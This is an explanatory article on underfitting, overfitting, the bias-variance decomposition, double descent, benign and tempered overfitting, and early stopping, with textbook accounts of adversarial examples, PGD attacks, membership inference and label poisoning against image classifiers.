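# Underfitting, overfitting and vulnerability to adversarial attacks

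## What do underfitting, overfitting and adversarial attack mean?

Underfitting and overfitting are two ways a machine-learning model can predict badly. An underfitted model misses patterns in its data. An overfitted model learns the patterns but also the noise, meaning accidental features of its training examples. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a model fail or reveal its training data. The best-known kind changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the model name the wrong object. A common claim is that overfitted models are easier to attack. Whether this is true depends on the attack and on what "overfitted" means, because the literature uses the word in at least three senses.

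### Training error, test error and the gap

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives examples with their answers and returns a model, a function that gives answers for new inputs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses mangoes as an example. Someone buys a few at a market, rates the colour and softness of each on a scale from 0 to 1, tastes them, and wants a rule for telling which of the remaining mangoes are good. Colour and softness make up the input x, "good" or "bad" is the label y, and the rule is the model f. A more common dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. When the answer is a number instead of a class, the task is called regression, and squared error replaces the number of mistakes as the measure of error.

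Training error is the share of mistakes a model makes on the examples it learned from. People care about the true risk, the probability of a mistake on a fresh example from the same source. Nobody can compute that without knowing the source, so practitioners measure the test error, the share of mistakes on examples kept out of training. Test error minus training error is the generalisation gap. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, strictly defines the gap using the true risk, which test error only estimates. With 1,000 test examples, a model whose true risk is 10% can easily show a test error of 8% or 12%.

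*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) illustrates underfitting and overfitting with points scattered around a sine wave. A straight line underfits because it cannot bend to follow the wave, so it is wrong about both the training points and new points. A very flexible curve can overfit by passing through every training point, which brings the training error to zero but fits the noise, so the curve predicts poorly between the points. The standard analysis splits prediction error into bias, which is the main problem with the line, and variance, which is the main problem with the curve. Underfitting is visible in the training error, but detecting overfitting requires fresh data.

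The line and the curve differ in capacity, the range of functions a model can represent. Adding parameters often raises capacity, but the parameter count is only a rough guide to it. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the family of curves sin(αx), which has one adjustable parameter but infinite capacity on the standard measure.

### Three meanings of "overfitting"

The flexible curve has everything wrong with it at once, so it leaves open which of its faults is the overfitting.

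Overfitting can mean that test error rises as capacity or training time grows. In the classical picture, richer models keep fitting the training data better, but past some point they predict worse. Calling a model overfit in this sense compares it with a smaller model, or the same model earlier in training, that would have done better.

Overfitting can also be defined for one model alone. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) calls a model overfitted if its generalisation gap is too large.

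Overfitting can also mean interpolating noisy data, where the model fits every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels. Papers on "benign overfitting" use the word in this sense. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, objects that in ordinary statistical usage "overfitting" implies worse predictions, so it can't be benign. Curth writes "benign interpolation" instead, and Sterkenburg and colleagues adopt the term. The objection seems fair, but the older phrase remains in common use.

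A model can show one of these without another. On the classical curve, test error starts rising before capacity reaches the interpolation threshold, the point at which the model can just fit all its training data, so test error can rise while the model still makes mistakes on the training set. Beyond the threshold, every model interpolates, but test error often falls again as capacity grows. Researchers call the whole curve double descent.

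The gap between training and test error can also widen while test error falls. If further training reduces a model's training error from 20% to 2% and its test error from 22% to 12%, the gap grows from 2 points to 10, but the training was still worthwhile.

A model can overfit even when the data contain no noise. Curth considers a nearest-neighbour rule, which answers each query by copying the answer of the closest training example. Its training error is zero because every training point is its own closest neighbour. For a new input, the closest example is some distance away, so its answer is slightly off. In a simulation with 100 training points, five input features and no noise in the answers, averaging over a moderate number of neighbours predicted better than copying one. The copying rule therefore has a gap between training and test error and more capacity than is good for it, even though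 there was no noise to fit.

These notions have one firm connection. Suppose the labels are so noisy that even the best possible rule errs with probability q. An interpolating model has zero training error and a true risk of at least q, so the gap between them is at least q. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that no amount of training data will shrink it below q. But this argument requires the fresh labels to be as noisy as the training labels. If 10% of the training labels in a two-class problem are flipped at random and the model is scored on clean test labels, an interpolating model can in principle have no gap. Interpreting an experiment on label noise therefore requires knowing whether its test labels were noisy or clean.

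A model can fit a lot of noise and still predict well. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) distinguishes the noise a model stores from the noise it expresses, meaning the noise that shows in its predictions at fresh inputs. Every interpolating model stores all the noise in its training data, but the harmless ones express none of it in the limit of unlimited data. Curth pictures such a model as a function that is smooth over most of the input space, with sharp spikes at the training points. A random test input seldom lands on a spike, but an attacker can search for one.

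The link between overfitting and attacks depends on which meaning of overfitting is used. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, study interpolation and find models that fit wrong labels and do well on ordinary test data but are easy to fool. Attacks on the privacy of training data exploit the gap between training and test performance. Rising test error also occurs in adversarial training, where developers train a model on attacked inputs, but there it is the error under attack that rises.

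### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the model gets it wrong. Sanyal and colleagues define two error rates that make this precise. For a model f and a random example with input x and label y,

natural error = P[f(x) ≠ y]

adversarial error = P[there is some z within distance γ of x with f(z) ≠ y].

Natural error is another name for the true risk. The distance γ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Adversarial error is never below natural error, because z may be x itself. The two are equal when γ is zero, and adversarial error never decreases as γ grows. In regression, the corresponding quantity is adversarial risk, the largest squared error within the budget, averaged over inputs.

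The mango example shows how far the two rates can differ. Suppose softness alone determines whether a mango is good. Bad mangoes are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, good ones evenly between 0.6 and 1, and there are equally many of each. One rule classifies mangoes as good above 0.5, and another classifies them as good above 0.41. Both have zero natural error, so an ordinary test set could not distinguish them. Now suppose a dishonest seller can shift any softness reading by up to 0.05. The first rule still makes no mistakes, but under the second, every bad mango with a softness above 0.36 can pass for good, and those are 5% of all mangoes.

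The definition assumes that a change within the budget does not alter the true class, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. If the budget is large enough to turn a cat into a dog, "dog" is the right answer. Under some papers' definitions, an input counts as an adversarial example only if the model classified the original correctly. An attacker may want one particular wrong answer, as a malware author needs "benign", or may accept any mistake.

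For images, researchers usually measure distance with one of three norms, each applied to the list of differences between the old pixel values and the new:

- ℓ∞ is the largest single difference. A budget of ε allows the attacker to change every pixel, but none by more than ε.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squared differences.
- ℓ0 counts how many values changed at all, by however much. (Mathematicians will say that it isn't strictly a norm.)

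A budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, shifting all of them by 8/255, a common ℓ∞ budget, gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ2 length of only 1, but that change is nearly 32 times the ℓ∞ budget. This is why *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of resistance to attack, has a separate CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ2 attacks, and why an adversarial error is hard to interpret unless the norm and budget are stated.

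Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that norm budgets are a poor match for real attackers, who have no reason to stay within ε. They defend the practice by arguing that a model that fails against these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. A model that withstands the small changes may still fail against realistic ones.

### How a gradient attack finds the input

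Trying every z within the budget is out of the question for an image, so attackers search. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work. It uses the same machinery as training, turned around. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. The attack holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. For an ℓ∞ budget ε it runs like this:

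1. Start from a random point z within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its sign tells the attacker, for each pixel, whether a higher or a lower value would make the model's answer worse.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the harmful direction.
4. Project back: wherever a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, reset it to the limit. Then return to step 2.

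Each round replaces z with Π(z + α · sign(∇L(z, y))), where L is the loss, ∇ its gradient with respect to the input, and Π the projection. For example, a pixel might have an original value of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and a step α of 2. If the random start puts it at 105 and its gradient stays positive, the first round moves it to 107. The second moves it to 109, which the projection reduces to 108, the highest value the budget allows.

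Mądry and colleagues used that budget and step size on CIFAR-10, with 7 steps per attack in training and 20 in their hardest test. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. A cruder related attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the full size ε. It still cut an ordinarily trained MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

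A search for adversarial examples can miss some that exist. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Its accuracy under attack fell only because the search improved. A measured adversarial error (here 54.2%, from the twenty-step attack) is therefore a lower bound on the true error. Mądry and colleagues give some reason to think that PGD gets close to the true error. When they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Carlini and colleagues warn that this can't be assumed for a new defence. Some defences only disrupt the gradients that the search relies on, so the search fails even though the adversarial examples still exist.

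### Other attacks, and what each attacker can do

Changing inputs after training is called evasion. According to the OECD's summary, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency, also covers privacy and poisoning attacks on predictive models. One attack of each kind, membership inference and label poisoning, is relevant to overfitting. In membership inference, the attacker has a record, such as a patient's file, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. They submit it to the model and look at the answer. If the model does better on its training data than on fresh data (a generalisation gap), an unusually good answer suggests that the record was in the training data. Researchers score these guesses by their membership advantage, which is roughly how far they beat chance. In label poisoning, the attacker flips some of the training labels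 before training so that the model fits the wrong ones. Careless annotators can produce the same data by accident.

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) separates what an attacker knows from what they can alter, and the attacks differ in both.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion with full access ("white-box") | The model, its parameters and its gradients | The input, within the budget |
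| Evasion with limited access ("black-box") | The model's answers to queries, or only a similar model of their own | The input, within the budget |
| Membership inference | The record in question and, usually, just the model's answers | Nothing |
| Label poisoning | Some or all of the training data | Training labels |

Attacks are more effective when the attacker has access to the model. Against the same CIFAR-10 network, seven steps of PGD using its own gradients cut accuracy to 50.0%. When Mądry and colleagues computed the attack on an independently trained copy and tested the original network on the resulting images, accuracy was 64.2%. Carlini and colleagues still advise testing a defence against an attacker who knows everything about it, on the security principle that a design won't stay secret. A model that withstands an attacker with full access will also withstand one with limited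 access, but a good score against the weaker attacker is little evidence of robustness to the stronger one.

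## How does prediction error divide into bias and variance?

Training on a different sample from the same source would produce a somewhat different model, with different mistakes. The bias-variance decomposition separates the error that persists across samples from the error that changes with the sample. For squared error, the decomposition is an exact identity. It does not imply the usual advice to choose a model that is neither too simple nor too flexible, and large neural networks often do well despite being very flexible.

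### Deriving the decomposition

Suppose the answers follow y = f*(x) + ε, where f* is the true pattern and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². A learning algorithm takes a training set D and returns a model f_D. For a fixed input x, suppose we repeatedly draw a new training set of the same size, train a model on it, and predict at x. Let E be the average over these draws and over the noise in a new answer y, and let m(x) = E[f_D(x)] be the average prediction.

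The first step separates out the noise. The error y − f_D equals ε + (f* − f_D), and squaring it gives ε², (f* − f_D)² and a cross term, 2ε(f* − f_D). The noise in a fresh answer is independent of the training set and averages zero, so the cross term averages zero too. This leaves

E[(y − f_D)²] = σ² + E[(f* − f_D)²].

The second step adds and subtracts the average prediction, so that f* − f_D = (f* − m) + (m − f_D). At a fixed x the first bracket is a constant, and the second averages zero by the definition of m. The cross term therefore vanishes again:

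E[(y − f_D)²] = σ² + (f* − m)² + E[(f_D − m)²]

expected error = noise + bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how widely the individual models' predictions scatter around that average. Averaging all three terms over x gives the figures for the whole problem. Nobody can tell from a single trained model's error how much is bias and how much is variance, so measuring them requires training models on many separate samples and comparing their predictions.

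The error rate in classification doesn't split this neatly. If the most common prediction for an input is wrong, some variance in the predictions lowers the error rate, because a few of the models will then be right.

### A worked example

Suppose a source produces 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its mean and variance are both 1. Someone estimates the mean by multiplying a single observation by a constant c. The estimate averages c, so its squared bias is (1 − c)². Its variance is c².

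| c | Estimate if the observation is 0 or 2 | Bias² | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 or 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At c = 0 the estimate ignores the data, which is the extreme case of underfitting. At c = 1 it is right on average but picks up all the noise in the sample. Halving the observation (c = 0.5) makes the estimate wrong on average but halves the total error. Predicting a new observation instead of the mean would add a noise term of 1 to the error in every row.

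The best c depends on the true mean, which is what the person is trying to estimate. For a true mean μ and a sample mean with variance v, the best c is μ²/(μ² + v), which is 0.9 when μ = 3 and v = 1. More data reduces v, which moves the best c towards 1. In practice, people choose such settings by measuring the error on held-out data. Multiplying the sample mean by a c below 1 is a simple case of regularisation, which is any technique that stops a model from fitting its training data as closely as it could.

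### Polynomials of rising degree

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*, show the same pattern with noisy points scattered around a cubic curve. A straight line gets many of the points wrong, while a cubic predicts very well. Predictions get worse as the degree rises further, and are terrible once it is just high enough for the curve to pass through every point.

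As with the sine wave, the straight line's problem is bias. From degree 3 upwards, ordinary least-squares fitting has no bias because the true curve is among the candidates, so extra degrees only add variance. The noise in n answers is a vector with n independent components, each of variance σ². A curve with p coefficients can reproduce p of those components, so its average variance at the training inputs is σ²p/n. With 20 points, a cubic has 4 coefficients and a variance of 0.2σ². A polynomial of degree 19 has 20 coefficients and a variance of σ², so it copies the noise in full at the training points, and it usually swings much further between them.

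Falling bias and rising variance give the U-shaped curve of test error against capacity. The survey *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) describes another classical argument for the same shape. With high probability, the true risk of every function in a class exceeds its training error by less than a term that grows like √(capacity/n), where n is the number of training examples. A richer class can fit the data better but has a weaker guarantee, so the classical advice is to enlarge the class until the two effects balance. However, this is only an upper bound on the error, so a model with a weak guarantee may still predict well. The statistician Leo Breiman was already asking in 1995 why neural networks with so many parameters didn't overfit.

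### What happens past the threshold

The decomposition doesn't require variance to keep rising with capacity. In the polynomial example, Nakkiran and colleagues also fitted a polynomial of degree 1,000, far higher than the number of points. Many polynomials of that degree pass through all the points, and the one that gradient descent found stayed close to the true cubic.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named this pattern "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. Their clearest experiment used 10,000 MNIST digits and a model built from random features, which are fixed random functions of the image. They trained only the weight on each feature. When several sets of weights fitted the data equally well, they chose the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights.

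With few features, the test error followed the U. It peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could just fit all 10,000 examples but had no ability to classify new digits. Beyond that point, the error fell below the bottom of the U. The limiting model, with infinitely many features, did best.

They found a similar curve for a network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits. Its interpolation threshold was at 40,000 parameters, one for each of the ten outputs on each example, or only about 50 hidden units. They also reported the pattern for random forests, which average many decision trees. That case is less convincing as evidence about capacity, because they first enlarged the trees until the trees interpolated, then increased the number being averaged, and averaging is a standard way to reduce variance.

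A single training example can show why the peak comes at the threshold. Suppose the true answer is always 0, but noise has made the recorded answer 1. A model with one feature predicts wx. If x is 0.1 in the training example, an exact fit needs w = 10, so the prediction for a fresh input with x = 1 is 10. Suppose instead that the model has 100 features, each equal to 1 or −1 at random. The smallest weights that fit the example are 0.01 in size, with signs matching its features. The features of a fresh input have new random signs, so most of the contributions cancel, and the prediction is typically about 0.1 from the true answer.

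An exact formula exists for minimum-norm regression when the p features are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With n examples, the variance is σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1, and σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1. For 100 examples this gives:

| Features | 50 | 90 | 98 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, in multiples of σ² | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

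The model is also biased above the threshold, because 100 examples can't determine 1,000 weights. Adding features therefore lowers the total error only if the variance falls by more than the bias² grows, as it evidently did in the MNIST experiment. Belkin and colleagues attribute this to smoothness. The norm of their model's weights was highest at the threshold and fell beyond it, and a small norm suits data in which similar inputs have similar answers.

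In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) then found the peak in larger networks. They trained versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, with layers of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise. Test error peaked where the networks could just fit the training set. Without the noise, test error on CIFAR-10 only plateaued near this threshold, although CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, produced a peak even with its original labels. Scoring the models on clean or noisy test labels only rescaled the curve.

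Their explanation is that effectively only one model fits the data at the threshold, so forcing it to fit even slightly wrong labels ruins it everywhere. Past the threshold, many models fit the data, and training tends to find a good one. They say they don't know why this happens in deep networks. In one of their experiments, averaging the predictions of several networks helped considerably near the threshold, which supports the idea that the peak is mostly variance. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* also reports what appears to be the peak in several direct measurements of variance. That thesis warns that test error alone can't show whether the trade-off holds, because variance may keep rising while bias falls faster.

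The threshold also depends on the training procedure. Nakkiran and colleagues define effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which a procedure reaches nearly zero training error. Longer training raises this complexity, so test error can also show double descent as training continues. More training data moves the peak in test error towards larger models. As a result, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 sentences raised the test loss for some sizes of translation model.

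These curves were new to many practitioners in 2018, but the underlying behaviour was not. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites work going back to a 1989 physics paper on learning Boolean functions.

### How a model can absorb noise harmlessly

A model beyond the threshold still fits every wrong label. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when this does little harm to a minimum-norm linear model. The inputs must have high variance in a small number of directions (weighted combinations of features), where the model can learn the signal, and low variance in a very large number of others, where it can fit the noise with little effect on its predictions.

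For example, suppose a model is trained on 100 examples with label noise of variance 1, and the inputs have 10 strong directions of variance 1 and 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.001. Each example has its own random combination of weak directions, with a squared length of about 10. To fit an error of 1 in one label, the model adds a little weight along that example's combination. A new input's combination is almost perpendicular to it. Their overlap is typically about 0.1, a hundredth of 10, so the wrong label shifts the new prediction by only about 0.01. The shifts from all 100 labels have random signs and together come to about 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the squared error. Learning the 10 strong directions from 100 examples adds roughly another 0.1 to the squared error, in line with the p/n rule for polynomials.

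Bartlett and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the cost of the noise is

σ²(k/n + n/R),

where k is the number of strong directions and R is an effective count of the weak ones. If the weak directions have variances λ, then R = (Σλ)²/Σλ², which is 10,000 in the example. With only 100 weak directions, n/R would be 1 and the noise would do serious damage. The total variance of the inputs must also be small compared with n, or the fit distorts the signal.

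These conditions can be narrow. Suppose the inputs have infinitely many directions and their distribution stays fixed as the sample grows. If the variance along the k-th direction falls as 1/(k^α · ln^β(k + 1)), overfitting is benign only when α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. Benign overfitting is much easier to obtain when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the sample. Whether overfitting is benign also depends on which interpolating model the algorithm selects. In linear regression, gradient descent started from zero selects the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm, so most of the theory covers that case. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to other norms and finds that, for some of them, results proved for Gaussian data can fail for other distributions.

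### Spikes around the training points

A model with only a few input features can't rely on a huge number of weak directions. It can still interpolate harmlessly if it has the spiky shape that Curth describes and the spikes are narrow enough. If 100 training points are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every label is off by 1, spikes 0.005 wide around each point cover half of the interval, while spikes 0.0001 wide cover 1%. For the total error to vanish as the sample size n grows, the spikes must narrow faster than 1/n, which makes their sides increasingly steep.

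Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, prove that this steepness is unavoidable for a broad class of kernel methods, which predict by combining the training answers according to how similar the inputs are. They consider models whose training error is clearly below the noise level but that are not much spikier than the minimum-norm interpolating function. If the number of input features is fixed, the excess error of such a model never falls below some fixed fraction of σ², however much data it is trained on. The result also covers infinitely wide ReLU networks in the regime where they behave like kernel methods.

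Haas and colleagues also produced benign overfitting on purpose by adding tiny, rapid waves to a network's activation function. The waves let the network fit the noise while the rest of its learned function stayed smooth. These networks interpolated small, noisy datasets with few input features and still predicted well.

A reader of Nakkiran and colleagues' post pointed out that the degree-1,000 polynomial behaved well because of how they had scaled the polynomials. Their high-degree terms were smaller than their low-degree ones, so the minimum-norm solution favoured low degrees. When the reader gave all the terms the same size, the high-degree fit overfitted badly. The team tried this at degree 10,000 and agreed, describing the curve as "a (relatively) smooth function + localized spikes". The degree-20 curve was wrong more globally. Both curves interpolate the same points, but the spiky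 one has a much lower test error.

According to earlier work reviewed by Peng and Yang (2026) in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, a regression model can interpolate its training data exactly and its ordinary squared error can still fall at the best achievable rate as data accumulate. However, Peng and Yang show that interpolation does raise the error under attack.

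### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that most networks people train in practice overfit in a way that falls between harmless and disastrous. They classify learning methods by what happens to the test error as the training set grows without limit.

| Type | Limit of the test error | Examples |
|---|---|---|
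| Benign | The lowest possible error | Local averaging with weights that become infinite at the training points |
| Tempered | A constant above the lowest possible error | Copying the nearest neighbour; joining the points with straight lines |
| Catastrophic | Infinite in regression; random guessing in classification | A polynomial with as many coefficients as points; some models at the double-descent peak |

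The nearest-neighbour rule is an example of tempered overfitting. If 10% of the training labels in a two-class problem are wrong, the rule will copy a wrong label to a new input about 10% of the time. More data brings the neighbour closer but doesn't make its label more reliable. The test error on clean labels therefore settles near 10%, whereas a benign method would reduce it to zero if the classes were otherwise easy to separate.

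Neural networks behaved much like this in experiments. Mallinar and colleagues trained a large image network to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, flipping different shares of the training labels. When the network interpolated, its test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and larger training sets didn't remove the effect. On images of the digits 0 and 1, networks came close to benign behaviour when the researchers stopped training before the networks had fitted the noise.

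They also derived how tempered certain kernel methods are. For the common Laplace kernel, the excess error tends to σ²/d, where σ² is the noise variance and d is the number of input dimensions. This limit equals the noise variance in one dimension and a tenth of it in ten. The derivation uses approximations that aren't fully rigorous, but simulations agreed with it closely.

The formula helps reconcile these experiments with the proofs of benign overfitting. Most of the proofs let the number of dimensions grow with the sample, while Mallinar and colleagues keep the task fixed and add data. A fixed task is the more realistic assumption, so tempered overfitting seems the better default expectation for networks that interpolate noisy labels. But the evidence comes from datasets of at most moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether some realistic tasks produce benign or catastrophic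 overfitting in networks.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* describes the same three types in terms close to bias and variance. In tempered overfitting, the bias disappears in the limit, but predictions at new inputs still vary with the noise in the sample. In catastrophic overfitting, bias remains too, so even the average prediction is wrong for some fraction of inputs.

### Does the trade-off still guide practice?

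Recent work is more sceptical about the practical importance of double descent than the original papers, which encouraged the view that bigger models are safe past the threshold. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the curve appears when researchers plot error against parameter count, which may be a poor measure of complexity in a neural network. It also notes that standard practices such as early stopping can remove the peak. This may explain why studies of how language models improve with scale generally don't find double descent. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 experiments, had already limited the finding to models trained without early stopping or regularisation.

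Belkin and colleagues noted another limit on where the modern regime applies. ImageNet, an image dataset, has about a million examples and a thousand classes, so a network might need around a billion parameters to interpolate it, more than many ImageNet networks had at the time. They concluded that the classical U-shaped curve was the better guide in such cases.

Even on benchmarks, the evidence for double descent depends on the set-up. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) found it on CIFAR-100 in the test loss but not in the error rate, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues found it in both.

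The second descent is less surprising when complexity is measured by something better than parameter count. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* uses effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the training data determine. In its experiments, this number rose and fell with test error, even though it was calculated from training data alone. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces double descent in both a linear model and a ResNet18, and argues that past the threshold, larger models fit the data equally well but are more compressible. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024), once a model fits the training data perfectly, the complexity it uses on training inputs diverges from the complexity it uses on test inputs. On any of these accounts, a network with more parameters can be simpler in the sense that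 affects its predictions.

The trade-off is therefore still a reason to control variance, but a poor reason to choose a small network. Belkin stresses that good prediction doesn't require interpolation, and that in some models some regularisation is provably better than an exact fit. Mallinar and colleagues' results with early stopping suggest that, when labels are noisy, a large network can predict better if training stops before it fits the noise than if training continues to zero error.

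## How does training for too long harm a model?

Gradient descent fits strong patterns quickly and much of the noise later, which is the only reason training can stop before the network fits the noise. When a model trains repeatedly on the same noisy data, its test error therefore often falls at first and then rises. Sometimes further training lowers the error again. Recent work on language models has also found that long training can cause damage that isn't really overfitting.

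### Why noise tends to arrive late

Linear regression shows the mechanism exactly. Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the training error. It helps to describe the inputs by directions that are uncorrelated across the training set, because the weight along each direction then changes independently of the others. Let λ be the variance of the training inputs along one direction, and ŵ the weight that fits the training data best. If the loss is half the mean squared error and η is the learning rate (the step size), each step changes the weight w by ηλ(ŵ − w). Every step closes a fraction ηλ of the remaining distance, so after t steps gradient descent has fitted the fraction

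1 − (1 − ηλ)^t.

For η = 0.1 this gives:

| Variance λ | Fitted after 50 steps | Fitted after 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 99% |

The directions that a model learns slowly also have the noisiest weights. If the true weight is w* and each answer is y = w*x + ε, the best-fitting weight is ŵ = Σxy/Σx² = w* + Σxε/Σx². Its noise variance is σ²/Σx² = σ²/(nλ), where n is the number of examples and λ is the mean of x². With 100 examples and σ² = 1, that is 0.01 for the strong direction and 1 for the weak one. Inputs that hardly vary along a direction provide little information about its weight, so noise largely determines the estimate. Because the model learns these directions late, most of the noise in the weights enters late in training.

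How much this harms predictions depends on how much fresh inputs vary along the weak direction. If they vary as little as the training inputs did, the noise adds only λ · σ²/(nλ) = σ²/n to the squared error, the same as for a strong direction. The harm is far greater when the training sample understates the true variance. Advani and Saxe (2017) analysed this situation in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, using inputs whose true variance is equal in every direction. With 81 features of variance 1 and 100 examples, random matrix theory predicts that the least varied direction in the sample will have a variance of about (1 − √0.81)² = 0.01 by chance.

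Suppose the true weight is 1 along a direction with sample variance 1, and 0.1 along the direction with sample variance 0.01. On average, these two directions add the following to the squared error on fresh inputs:

| Steps | 0 | 10 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added error | 1.01 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

Training error falls throughout, but after 5,000 steps the model is hardly better on these directions than it was before training.

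Advani and Saxe found that long training does the most harm when a model has as many parameters as training examples, which is also where the double-descent peak occurs. At that point, the sample variance in some directions is very close to zero. A larger model is safer. With 400 features and 100 examples, 300 directions have no sample variance, so gradient descent never changes their weights, and the other 100 have variances of at least about 1. The unchanged weights keep their starting values, which therefore need to be small.

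### Networks learn shared patterns before wrong labels

Networks with several layers learn in a similar order, although they don't learn each direction independently. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) reviews earlier theory in which deep linear networks, which have nothing nonlinear between their layers, learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and memorise noise late.

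The evidence for ordinary networks is experimental. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that image networks could fit completely random labels without needing substantially longer training, which raised the question of whether networks memorise real data too. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared training on real images with training on random noise. They trained a network for one epoch (one pass through the training data) from each of 100 random starting points. The network was consistently right or consistently wrong about many of the real images. With random noise, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. The images the network consistently got right presumably share patterns with many others.

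Arpit and colleagues put random labels on 20% to 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels. These networks overfitted in two senses, since their test error rose with training time and they fitted noise. As they did so, the share of held-out images with an adversarial example nearby rose sharply. This is early evidence that training on wrong labels for too long makes a network easier to fool.

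The same experiments show that memorisation depends on regularisation as well as training time. Dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random units during training, greatly slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

### Learning curves and early stopping

A learning curve plots training error and held-out error against training time. If both errors are still high and close together, the model is underfitting. If both are falling, training is still helping, even if the gap between them is widening. If the held-out error has started to rise while the training error keeps falling, the model is overfitting.

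The point at which further training starts to harm a model can depend on whether harm is measured by the loss or by the share of mistakes. Suppose a classifier gets 12 of 100 test examples wrong, giving the right answer a probability of 0.3 on those and 0.8 on the others. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the right answer, is 0.34. After more training it gets only 10 wrong, but it gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 on those and 0.99 on the others. The loss has doubled to 0.70 although the model makes fewer mistakes, because it is now very confident when it is wrong.

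Early stopping ends training when the error on a validation set, which is data kept out of training for this purpose, stops improving. After each epoch, the developer measures this error and saves the model if the error is the lowest so far. Training stops after, for example, ten epochs without improvement, and the developer keeps the saved model instead of the last one. Because the developer used the validation error to choose the model, that error slightly underestimates the error on new data, so a fair final estimate requires separate test data. In adversarial training, the relevant error is the one measured under attack.

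Stopping early resembles ridge regression, which adds a penalty of k times the sum of squared weights to the training error. Ridge regression shrinks the weight along a direction of variance λ to λ/(λ + k) of its value without the penalty. Stopping gradient descent after t steps at learning rate η is comparable to using k = 1/(ηt), which is 0.2 for 50 steps at η = 0.1.

| Variance λ | Fitted after 50 steps | Fitted by ridge with k = 0.2 |
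|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 83% |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 4.8% |

Both methods fit little of the weak direction, but early stopping shrinks the strong one less. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved that, when steps are infinitesimally small and time is matched to penalty in this way, early stopping's error in estimating the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) shows that the two methods match exactly if each direction has its own penalty. In the example, the penalties would be about 0.005 for the strong direction and 0.195 for the weak one.

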